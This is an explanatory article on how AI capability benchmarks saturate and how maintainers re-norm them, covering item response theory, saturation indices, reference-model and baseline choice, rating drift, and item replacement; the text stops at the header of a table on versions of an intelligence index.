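# Re-norming AI benchmarks: keeping capability tests sensitive and comparable as models improve

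## How a benchmark stops telling models apart, and what norming means

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to AI models to measure and compare what they can do. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. Developers quote scores when they release a model, buyers use them to choose between products, and policymakers consult them. A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they still fail some of its items. Models have improved so fast that many benchmarks stop separating the best ones within two years of release, and the people who maintain those benchmarks must then change them or accept this limit. Psychologists had the same problem with IQ tests, though it developed more slowly, because each generation scored higher than the last. They responded by re-norming the tests, which is one of several remedies that AI evaluators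 can adapt.

Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 hacking challenges from four security competitions, no longer distinguishes between the best models. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic ran 35 of the challenges on its model Claude Mythos Preview, ten times each, and the model solved every challenge every time. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored 100%. Yet the two models differ widely on other tests in Mythos Preview's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. Mythos Preview also reliably turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, which Opus 4.6 had done only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative"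 about the best models.

Even for a single model, a perfect score is an imprecise measure of ability. Suppose the 35 challenges are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. A model that can solve only 92% of the pool would still solve all 35 about one time in twenty. A perfect score is therefore consistent with a failure rate of 8% as well as with a failure rate of zero.

### Floor, ceiling and sensitivity

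The floor of a test is the score a model gets without any of the ability being tested, such as 25% for guessing among four options. The ceiling is the best score a flawless model could reach. A test is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates them.

The ceiling often lies below 100% because some items contain mistakes or have no solution. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives two examples. In ExploitGym, models try to turn each of 898 real vulnerabilities into an attack that runs code of the attacker's choice. Its creators estimated that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities allow this in the default setting, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the ceiling. For CyberGym, Epoch AI found about 5% of the task descriptions too vague and put the ceiling at 95%, but suspected that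 the true ceiling was lower and that Mythos Preview had effectively reached it. CyberGym still separated Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6, but if Epoch AI is right, it can do little to distinguish their successors.

When two models both score near a benchmark's maximum, people can wrongly conclude that they are equally capable. In spring 2026, some commentators concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and that talk of a leap in capability was hype. Epoch AI traced this impression partly to tests of an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Newer benchmarks that left room for higher scores, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large gap between the models in the ability to build attacks.

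The scoring rule can create a ceiling too. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps). On one of them, ALE-Bench, a contest score separates the top ten agents, but they all tie when the grading gives no credit beyond the level of the median human.

A maintainer tries to protect two properties of a test, sensitivity and comparability. Sensitivity is how well the test separates models of slightly different ability at a given level of ability. Comparability lets readers place scores from different dates or test versions on the same scale. If the maintainer never changes the test, it stays comparable, at least nominally, but loses sensitivity as models improve.

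### The item response curve

Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, makes the loss of sensitivity exact. It estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together, on one scale. In its two-parameter form, the chance P that a model gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The symbol θ (theta) stands for the model's ability and b for the item's difficulty. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is one half. As θ rises above b, P climbs towards 1 along an S-shaped curve, and a sets how steep the climb is. The same equation has a simpler form:

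ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Log-odds rise in a straight line with ability, while the percentage score flattens out. A three-parameter version of the curve adds a term for lucky guesses, which the two-parameter version lacks.

Statisticians measure what a single answer reveals about θ by its Fisher information. Write x = 1 for a right answer and x = 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of the answer is x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P), and its slope with respect to θ works out at a(x − P). The information is the variance of that slope. Since x has variance P(1 − P), the result is

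information = a²P(1 − P)

An answer is therefore most informative when its outcome was most uncertain. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. The figures below assume a = 1.

| Chance of success | Ability minus difficulty | Information per item | Items needed to match 100 items at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
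| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.16 | 156 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

To measure ability equally precisely, a test needs about 5 times as many items at 95% success as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%. With 100 items that two models each get right about half the time, the standard error of each model's estimated ability is 0.2, and the test separates the models with 95% confidence if their odds of success differ by a factor of about 1.7. With 100 items that both get right about 99% of the time, the standard error is close to 1, and the odds have to differ by a factor of roughly 16. If a model gets every item right, the best-fitting value of θ is infinite, and the data give only a lower limit on it.

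A designer can choose where a test is most sensitive but cannot make it highly sensitive at every ability level. Take 1,000 items with a = 1. If they all share one difficulty, their total information is 250 for a model exactly at that difficulty and about 18 for a model four units above it. If the designer instead spreads the difficulties evenly from four units below that point to four units above it, the totals for the same two models are about 120 and 62. The spread-out test measures current models less precisely but stays sensitive for longer as models improve. Items with a higher a involve a similar trade-off. At its own difficulty, an item with a = 2 carries four times the information of an item with a = 1, but 2.94 units above that difficulty it carries less than a quarter as much (0.011 against 0.0475).

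Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build an economic model on this logic. An item discriminates best when its difficulty matches the ability of the leading models. It discriminates less well as the two diverge, and less still if developers have trained on the item or tuned their systems to its format. A benchmark's validity is the weighted sum of its items' discriminating power, and its scores become noisier as validity falls. If the items stay fixed while ability rises, the useful signal comes increasingly from a shrinking group of hard items, until the models solve those as well. Esposito and Zhang assume the shape of the discrimination function rather than estimating it from data. The IRT curve gives a reason to expect such a shape, since a²P(1 − P) also peaks where ability equals difficulty.

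A benchmark's sensitivity depends on the ability of the models being tested, so a benchmark can separate models well overall but barely separate the strongest ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, audited 158 benchmarks using the scores that developers reported for 117 models between 2025 and April 2026. Their measure of discrimination combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range with the spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles. A separate measure captures how much room remains above current scores, giving strong models extra weight. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, scored 0.69 for discrimination but only 0.12 for remaining room. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects, scored 0.66 and 0.63. AIME still separated weak models from strong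 ones, but it had almost no room left to separate the strong ones from each other.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports a score of 100% on AIME 2025 for GPT-5.2 Thinking, up from 94% for the previous version. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, says on its *AIME* page that the benchmark is saturated and that it no longer runs new models on it. In its last ranking, from April 2026, the top model scored 98.13%, and GPT-5.2 tied with another model for second place at 96.88%. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.2 is about three points higher than Vals AI's, possibly only because of a different set-up, and that difference is more than twice the gap between first and second place.

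### How common saturation is

The broadest count, in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), covers 60 text benchmarks, most of them drawn from reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not near a ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

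Akhtar and colleagues measure this with a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and near 0 when it is large. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error of the gap was 3.4 points, so R was about 0.30 and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top five spanned 11.4 points and the index was 0.22. They count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks (48%) were highly saturated.

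Two features of the index make this share less certain than it looks. First, the formula doesn't check whether scores are near the ceiling. LiveBench, whose maintainers regularly replace its questions, got an index of 0.99 with its best models at about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Some of the 29 may therefore tell models apart again. Second, the formula replaces the number of items with its square root to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, so MATH-500 counts as if it had about 22 problems. With all 500, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the index drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which is in the "low" band. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change for every benchmark, only 18% stayed in their original band, although their order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The study is good evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated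 than others, but weaker evidence that half of them are saturated.

For each benchmark, the team recorded properties that might explain how saturated it was. The main analysis used 14, including age, citations, number of items, languages, answer format, how the items were written, whether the answers were public, and known faults. Age and number of items had the most consistent effects. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, though this trend alone was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, as the information formula predicts. Several features thought to prevent saturation made no visible difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers were no more durable than multiple-choice ones, and multilingual benchmarks looked more durable only because they were younger, at 33 months on average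 compared with 49 for English-only ones.

Benchmarks with private answers were about as saturated as public ones, whereas benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimising against a familiar type of test even when they cannot see its items. A simpler explanation also follows from the IRT curve. Secrecy guards against contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, but a model's ability θ can still rise past an item's difficulty b through real improvement. Experts can write items with a higher b, which delays saturation.

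The evidence that expert-written benchmarks resist saturation better is much stronger than the evidence that keeping a benchmark private does not help. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a comparison of 4 with 56 could miss a substantial benefit. The expert-written benchmarks tended to be newer, which may explain some of their apparent advantage. But some of them, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, which supports the case for expertise.

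If a benchmark covers a well-defined skill and its items are sound, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered the skill. It becomes a problem when people keep using the scores to rank models or track progress.

### Norms and re-norming

A raw score of 31 out of 40 means little until someone says how other people did. Norming supplies this: it gives scores meaning by comparison with the performance of a stated group. IQ tests are the best-known example. Psychologists give a new test to a large sample of people, find the mean m and the standard deviation s of the raw scores, and convert any later raw score x by a formula of this kind:

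IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

The average member of the sample scores 100 by construction, and someone one standard deviation above average scores 115. The score shows a person's position within a group, not how many problems they can solve.

However, the group changes over time. Through the twentieth century, people in many countries did better and better on the same tests, a rise called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it. *The Flynn Effect* (Trahan et al., 2014) estimates the rise at about 2.93 IQ points per decade. Old norms therefore inflate the scores of new test-takers. The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children was published in 1949 and first revised in 1974. At the estimated rate, the same average child in 1974 would have scored about 107 on the 1949 norms and 100 on the new ones.

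Re-norming means norming again on a newer group, usually with revised items. It makes the scale useful again for decisions about people now. For example, a cut-off at 70, two standard deviations below the mean, is meant to pick out a little over 2% of children. If every child has gained 7 points since the last norming, the same cut-off on the old norms picks out only about 0.7%, and a school that uses it to allot extra help misses most of the children it meant to reach. With new norms, the cut-off immediately picks out the intended share again.

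The drawback of re-norming is that it hides the rise in performance. The average score was 100 in 1949 and 100 again after each revision, in 1974, 1991, 2003 and 2014. Someone who had only those averages would conclude that performance had not changed in 65 years. Psychologists know it rose because they gave the old and new versions of a test to the same people, and because some armies kept their conscripts' raw scores. The general remedy is to have old and new tests overlap, which is also standard practice in large American testing programmes such as the SAT and NAEP.

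Re-norming in this broad sense combines changing the norm group with changing the test, and the two have different effects. Changing the norm group only moves and stretches the scale. Two people with the same raw score x get the same IQ under any values of m and s, so new norms alone cannot separate test-takers who tie at the ceiling. Only new items, or a finer way of scoring the old ones, can do that. The same distinction applies to AI, where the norm group may be a single AI model, called the reference model, whose performance fixes a point on the scale. Changing the reference model but keeping the same items is called re-referencing. On Cybench, it would change the scores of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 but leave them tied.

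AI models improve much faster than IQ scores rose, which strains the comparison with IQ tests. In the 25 years before the first Wechsler revision, the average child moved by about half a standard deviation. The old and new populations overlapped almost entirely, and most items remained informative about both. AI models cross the whole range of a test in a few years. The 2021 paper that introduced the MATH problems reported a best score of 6.9%, according to Akhtar and colleagues, and by 2025 OpenAI's o3 had scored 99.2% on the 500-problem version. In log-odds, that is a rise from about −2.6 to +4.8. An item with a = 1 at the midpoint of this range provides only about a tenth of its peak information at either end. A maintainer who wants to connect the models of 2021 with those of 2025 therefore has few items that measure both well.

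The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the evaluation organisation METR, adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Maintainers can make a test sensitive again by changing it, but a score on the new version no longer means what the same score meant on the old one. Leaving the test unchanged keeps the record continuous, but each new model then scores near 100%, whatever it can do.

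## The case for re-norming against reference models

When maintainers have to change a saturated test, they can keep the meaning of its scores stable by stating them relative to a particular AI model. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) suggest this for their AIQ Benchmark, a battery of reasoning and memory tests. They expect the current items to become too easy for future models, so they propose to keep updating the items and to re-norm the scores periodically against reference models.

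Relative scores suit the way people use benchmarks. A company that already uses one model wants to know how much better the next one is, and "1.6 times the odds of success" is a more direct answer than a score of 94.9%. Norming on a model is also cheap, because the maintainer only has to run one old model on the new items, while a publisher of IQ tests has to recruit a large sample of people. Norming on a model also still works where models have passed the best human scores.

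### Why the human norms ran out

The team started with human norms. They adapted 11 subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used IQ test for adults, and left out subtests that require drawing or handling objects. They gave the test to six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and clinical psychologists scored the answers.

Three of the six models reached the maximum working memory index score of 150. All six got the top mark of 19 on repeating strings of numbers and on general knowledge. That mark is three standard deviations above the human average, and only about one person in 740 reaches it, so a human sample contains almost nobody who could be used to calibrate the scale any higher. On verbal comprehension, five of the six models scored at the 99th percentile or above.

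The models scored much lower on perceptual reasoning. Five scored between 50 and 58, below the first percentile, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81. All six scored 1 on spotting what was missing from a picture. The Wechsler scale could therefore do little to separate the models on memory, where they scored too high, or on perception, where most scored too low.

### The AIQ Benchmark and its reference model

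The replacement has nine subtests and 428 multiple-choice items. Vocabulary accounts for 184 of them. Two subtests of 39 items each use the same kind of algebra puzzle, one in words and the other in pictures. Another 45 items require finding the next step in a visual pattern, and 49 require identifying what is missing from an image. The four memory subtests have 18 items each, with sequences of up to 1,600 elements, compared with at most nine in the Wechsler test.

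Galatzer-Levy and colleagues compared six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, with a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log-odds of a right answer = intercept + model effect + subtest effect + item effect

The model effect is "fixed", so the regression estimates a separate number for each model. Gemini 1.5 Flash is the reference, so its effect is zero by definition, and every other model's effect is its advantage over 1.5 Flash. The subtest and item effects are "random", so the regression treats item difficulties, for example, as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. If most models fail an item, the regression estimates that it is hard, but pulls the estimate towards the average because six models' answers are weak evidence about a single item.

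The items varied widely in difficulty, and the odds of success on an item one standard deviation harder than average are about a sixth of those on an average item. In item response theory, this regression is the two-parameter curve with the same discrimination, a = 1, for every item. The model effect corresponds to ability, and the subtest and item effects together correspond to difficulty with its sign reversed.

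Raising e to the power of a model's effect gives its odds ratio, which is its odds of success on an item divided by the reference model's odds on that item. The last two columns below restate the results with 3.0 Flash as the reference.

| Gemini model | Log-odds, 1.5 Flash = 0 | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Log-odds, 3.0 Flash = 0 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | −3.47 | 0.03 |
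| 1.5 Pro | 0.52 | 1.68 (1.09–2.57) | −2.95 | 0.05 |
| 2.5 Flash | 1.69 | 5.44 (3.40–8.70) | −1.78 | 0.17 |
| 2.5 Pro | 2.32 | 10.22 (6.15–16.97) | −1.15 | 0.32 |
| 3.0 Flash | 3.47 | 31.97 (17.40–58.75) | 0 | 1 |
| 3.1 Pro | 3.95 | 51.92 (26.59–101.38) | 0.48 | 1.62 |

The regression's odds ratio of 51.92 is larger than the ratio calculated from the raw scores. The published accuracies correspond to 284 right answers (66%) for 1.5 Flash and 406 (95%) for 3.1 Pro, so the odds of a right answer over the whole test rose from about 2 to about 18, a factor of roughly 9. The regression gives a higher figure because it compares the models on the same item. Pooling the items dilutes the change, since a model cannot gain right answers on items that the reference model already solves.

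### Re-referencing changes the labels, new items change the sensitivity

On the original scale, 3.0 Flash has an effect of 3.47 and 3.1 Pro has an effect of 3.95. Making 3.0 Flash the reference means subtracting 3.47 from every model's effect and adding 3.47 to the intercept. This changes neither the predicted chance of success on any item nor the difference of 0.48 between the two models.

The uncertainty of that difference also stays the same. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues give standard errors only for comparisons with 1.5 Flash, which are 0.31 for 3.0 Flash and 0.34 for 3.1 Pro. Both figures include the uncertainty about 1.5 Flash, which cancels when the two newer models are compared. Allowing for this, the standard error of the 0.48 gap is roughly 0.4, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.3. 3.1 Pro got 406 items right and 3.0 Flash got 398, a difference too small to establish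 that 3.1 Pro is the better model.

Re-referencing makes the result easier to read. Someone who sees odds ratios of 31.97 and 51.92 may think the difference between them is large. With 3.0 Flash as the reference, the odds ratio is 1.62, and the regression gives the standard error of that comparison directly.

The maintainers need different items to separate the two models reliably. Vocabulary and the four memory subtests make up 256 of the 428 items, and on those 3.0 Flash made three mistakes and 3.1 Pro made one. 1.5 Flash had already scored 95.7% on Vocabulary, which left later models little room to improve. If the items within a subtest are equally hard, the 184 Vocabulary items together provide about 3 units of Fisher information about 3.0 Flash, while the 49 items about incomplete images, on which it scored 69%, provide about 10.

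About 130 new items that both models solve roughly half the time would be enough for a gap of 0.48 to reach 95% confidence, if the gap is as large on the new items as on the old ones. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues themselves consider the current items unlikely to detect change in future generations of models. Their proposal therefore depends on replacing items, and the new reference model only sets the zero point for the new scores.

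### One model or a distribution of models?

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues write in their introduction that they normalise the tests against "the distribution of model performance", but their analysis does not produce an IQ-style norm. Such a norm needs the mean and standard deviation of a defined population, and the paper reports accuracies and odds ratios relative to one model. It contains no quotient, despite the benchmark's name. The team also tested six OpenAI models, but the regression covers only Gemini. They plot distributions of average accuracy, made by resampling the answers 2,000 times. These plots do not supply a norm, because averages of many resampled answers tend towards a bell shape on almost any test.

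The Gemini results illustrate what a true distribution norm would do. The six model effects have a mean of 1.99 and a standard deviation of 1.57, which puts 1.5 Flash at 81, 3.0 Flash at 114 and 3.1 Pro at 119 on an IQ-style scale. If the maintainer dropped the two 1.5 models as obsolete, 3.0 Flash would fall to 109 and 3.1 Pro to 116. The gap between them would grow from 5 points to 7 without either model answering any new questions.

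Psychologists limit this problem by defining a population, such as the adults of one country, and sampling from it. AI models have no agreed population, so a maintainer could count every public model, one per developer, or only those in wide use, and each choice would give a different mean and spread. A single reference model at least gives the zero an exact meaning.

But using a single reference model creates two problems. If 1.5 Flash happened to do badly on these items, all five odds ratios are too high. Its particular strengths and weaknesses also affect every comparison. A panel of reference models reduces both problems. If the models' errors are independent and of similar size, averaging four models halves the error in the zero point. A panel costs more to run on each new set of items, and its members have to stay the same between re-normings.

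Some evaluations lose that stability because they take their references from the systems being tested. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares harnesses, the software through which a model works as an agent, and scores each against the best result among them. Adding a strong harness can therefore change the scores of the others.

### Scores between two reference models

Many benchmarks report percentages or points that have no common unit, which makes averaging them awkward. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a method with two reference scores, which the company used while developing Beam, a language model whose parameters anyone can download. For a raw score s, a lower reference score f and an upper reference score h, the normalised score is

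z = (s − f) / (h − f)

A model scores 0 if it matches the lower reference and 1 if it matches the upper reference. The lower reference was a model that Reflection aimed to at least match, and the upper reference was a stronger model that was the current target. As Beam improved, the developers replaced the upper reference with stronger models.

Suppose f is 40, h is 60 and a model scores 55. Its normalised score is 15/20, or 0.75. If the developers then adopt a target model that scores 80, the normalised score halves to 15/40, or 0.375, even though the model's performance hasn't changed. Reflection therefore warns that aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references.

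Raising h also halves the differences between models on that benchmark. This reduces the benchmark's weight in an average and can reverse a ranking, which re-referencing a single scale cannot do. For example, two benchmarks each have references at 40 and 60. Model A scores 55 on the first and 50 on the second, and model B scores 50 and 54. A leads with a normalized average of 0.625 to B's 0.60. If h on the first benchmark rises to 80, B leads with 0.475 to A's 0.44.

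The choice of normalisation method matters less within a single benchmark. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) applied four methods to results on the same 522 coding tasks. The averages ranged from 0.297 to 0.322, and the systems ranked in the same order under all four.

Reflection retains normalised values below 0 and above 1, so the formula adds no ceiling. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well agents tune the settings of machine-learning systems, uses the same formula with fixed references but limits scores to between −1 and 1. This stops a task from dominating the average when its two references are close together, but it also means that a system that just reaches the upper reference gets the same score as one that far exceeds it.

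A physical limit can sometimes replace the upper reference model. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests code that agents write for AI chips, awards 0.5 for matching the speed of a reference program and 1 for reaching the hardware's limit. Its maintainers do not have to raise that upper point when models improve, but few abilities have a limit that engineers can calculate.

### When the reference model is the opponent

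On the AIQ Benchmark a new reference leaves the items unchanged. In a pairwise benchmark, by contrast, a judge model reads two answers to the same prompt, one from the model under test and one from a baseline model, and picks the better. The score is the share of prompts on which the tested model wins. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical description of such contests, gives the chance that model i beats model j as

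P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where each s is a model's strength. This is the item response curve with a = 1 and the opponent's strength in the place of difficulty. A stronger baseline makes every item harder at once, even if the prompts stay the same, so changing the reference model can restore sensitivity here.

*AlpacaEval*, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, first used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as its baseline. GPT-4 beat that model on 95.3% of prompts, and at that win rate a comparison provides less than a fifth of the information it provides at 50%. The maintainers therefore made GPT-4 Turbo the baseline in version 2.0, which moved the scale's midpoint up to a model near the top of the old leaderboard.

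However, the maintainers changed the judge and its scoring method at the same time, so a difference between a model's old and new win rates reflects both the stronger opponent and the different judging. A single update also did not keep the benchmark current. AlpacaEval's documentation reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between its win rates, corrected for answer length, and Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human votes. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.75 across 23 models. The ageing baseline, the ageing judge and the different selection of models may each have contributed to the lower figure.

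Arena-Hard, which uses harder prompts, went through a similar change. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, the first version compared models with GPT-4-0314 on 500 prompts, and the best of the 72 models listed averaged 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maintainers switched to o3-mini for the main prompts of version 2.0. Some users also choose their own baselines, so an Arena-Hard score means little unless its source names the baseline. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), for example, used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

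A constant can't reliably convert strengths measured against one baseline into strengths measured against another, because LLM judges are inconsistent. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that on some prompts a judge prefers model A to B and B to C, yet C to A. This happened on 4–8% of prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, depending on which three models it compared, and on 21–23% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The cycles disappeared when the team averaged the stronger judge's preferences over all prompts, but the rankings of 20 models still varied with the baseline.

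Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament in which every model plays every other. This raised agreement with Chatbot Arena, measured by Kendall's rank correlation, from 0.821 to 0.863, but a new entrant to a field of 20 has to play 20 opponents instead of one. They also offer a version that matches the newcomer with about five opponents of similar strength.

The best evidence on choosing a single baseline comes from Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They had 22 models answer the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, used each model in turn as the baseline, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from comparing every pair of models. Models in the middle of the field made the best baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking,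 compared with 0.818 for the one based on o3, the strongest model.

Using o3 as the baseline makes the test less informative for the same reason saturation does. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't help rank the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the two models get different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini, the highest share among the 22 baselines tested. By this measure, the maintainers' switch to o3-mini was a good choice.

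Even with the best baseline, the benchmark has too few prompts. An evaluator needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 55% of them against another. Getting that many takes about 1,010 prompts in total with o3-mini as the baseline and 1,370 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750.

Adding baselines helped, but less than avoiding a bad one. A single baseline chosen at random reached an average correlation of 0.92, ten points higher than using the strongest model as the baseline. This fits *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025), which found that with most strong judges, one reference system worked about as well as full pairwise comparison. A well-chosen single reference therefore seems adequate for ranking a broad range of models. A panel mainly protects against a poor choice, which maintainers are prone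 to make because the leading model looks like the natural standard.

### Ratings whose midpoint moves

Tournament ratings don't need a reference model, but without one the zero point depends on which models are included. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, rated 288 models by treating their published scores on 452 benchmarks as head-to-head contests, then rescaled the ratings to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. This is the IQ formula with different constants and, unlike the AIQ analysis, it norms on a distribution of models.

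The 50 is the average for whichever models are in the tournament at the time. When stronger models join, the average rises and an older model's rating falls, even if its answers have not changed. Hudson reports that established models typically move by less than 2 points between runs, and advises against comparing absolute scores across large additions of data. Small shifts can add up when new models appear often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records new models on its public leaderboards almost every day in early October 2026.

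Reflection's in-house arena avoids the drift by comparing candidates with a panel of models but fixing the scale to a single, identifiable one. Each candidate competes with six anchor models on 455 prompts. The anchors range from weak to strong, so the contests are informative at several levels of ability. The scale is fixed by setting GLM 5.2 at 1,000 points. Beam scored about 1,044, which implies that it should beat GLM 5.2 in 56.5% of contests. Human raters preferred it in 56.3%, though this close match covers only one pair of models.

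### What a good reference model needs

A reference model has to remain available, because the maintainer must run it on every new set of items. Developers withdraw old models, as OpenAI did with text-davinci-003. AlpacaEval keeps that model's answers on file, so people can still compute scores on the first version's scale, but stored answers are no use for new prompts. Models with downloadable parameters are safer, since an evaluator can keep a copy. With a panel, the maintainer can also replace members one at a time while the others keep the scale fixed. The repeat runs still cost money, and METR re-tested only some of its older models when it revised its tasks.

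The reference model also needs fixed settings. Arena lists Claude Opus 5.5 at "high" and at "max" effort as separate entries, so a model's name alone does not identify a level of performance. A usable record of its results specifies the exact version, prompt, reasoning effort, tools and time or token limit, as well as the judge in pairwise tests. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, notes that results from the GPT-4.1 judge added in 2025 are not comparable with the published leaderboard, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

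Finally, the reference should score in the middle of the range on the items in use. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a trial with ten prompts and as few as three models was enough to identify poor baselines, so a maintainer can check this with a small trial before a full run. Maintainers have to repeat the check as models improve, because a mid-range model soon becomes a weak one. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 66% on the present AIQ items, but on items hard enough to challenge the successors of 3.1 Pro it would probably score close to the 20–25% expected from guessing. Its measured log-odds would then reflect luck more than ability. The maintainers would need a newer reference, such as 2.5 Pro or 3.0 Flash, and have to run it on both the old and the new items to connect the two scales.

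## The case for replacing the items and accepting a break in the record

Connecting an old scale to a new one takes work, and many people who use benchmarks would gain little from it. A company choosing a model in December 2026 wants to know which current model will do its work best. Comparisons with the models of 2024 don't affect that choice. On this view, maintainers should remove items once they stop separating current models, even if nobody can then compare new scores with old ones.

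Saturated items also dilute the differences that other items reveal. Suppose an index averages ten tests. One model beats another by 10 points on six of them, and both score close to 100% on the other four. The index shows a gap of about 6 points. If the maintainer replaced the four saturated tests with ones as sensitive as the rest, the gap would be 10 points.

Freezing a test also preserves its mistakes. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, lists its corrections in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. It fixed 16 answer keys in a 100-question test on long documents. On a coding test, it raised the time limit for running a program from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct programs had counted as failures. Both corrections made new scores slightly incomparable with old ones, but few users would prefer the uncorrected tests.

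### From GLUE to live benchmarks

At first, researchers replaced whole benchmarks. GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks from 2018, lasted about a year before models passed its human baseline. Its successor, SuperGLUE, appeared in 2019 with eight tasks and kept only the two hardest from GLUE. It had its own leaderboard, and its scores were not on a common scale with GLUE's. Models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE in early 2021, and neither test can separate today's leading models.

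Facebook's Dynabench, launched in 2020, continually replaced its test questions. People wrote questions designed to fool a current model. Researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on those questions, and used it as the target for the next round. Each finished round remained available as a fixed dataset with its own scores. Facebook later handed the platform to MLCommons, an industry consortium. Dynabench never became a standard way to compare leading models.

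LiveCodeBench and LiveBench, both from 2024, draw on new material instead. LiveCodeBench collects fresh problems from the programming-contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem has a date, so an evaluator can limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ends. Old scores remain valid for the period they cover, and two models can be compared if they were tested on problems from the same period. But new contest problems are not necessarily harder than old ones, so the test can still become too easy as models improve. Artificial Analysis removed LiveCodeBench from its main index in January 2026 and no longer reports it.

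LiveBench's maintainers planned to replace about a sixth of its questions each month, renewing the whole test every six months, but some releases came several months apart. Each score is tied to a dated release. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless described LiveBench as stagnating, so regular replacement had not kept it able to distinguish the strongest models.

### Five versions of one index in ten months

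Artificial Analysis puts sensitivity first in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on about ten tests. The company changed the Index's contents five times between January and October 2026.

| Version in 2026 | Tests dropped | Tests added | Tests revised or upgraded | Weights: agents / coding / science / general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
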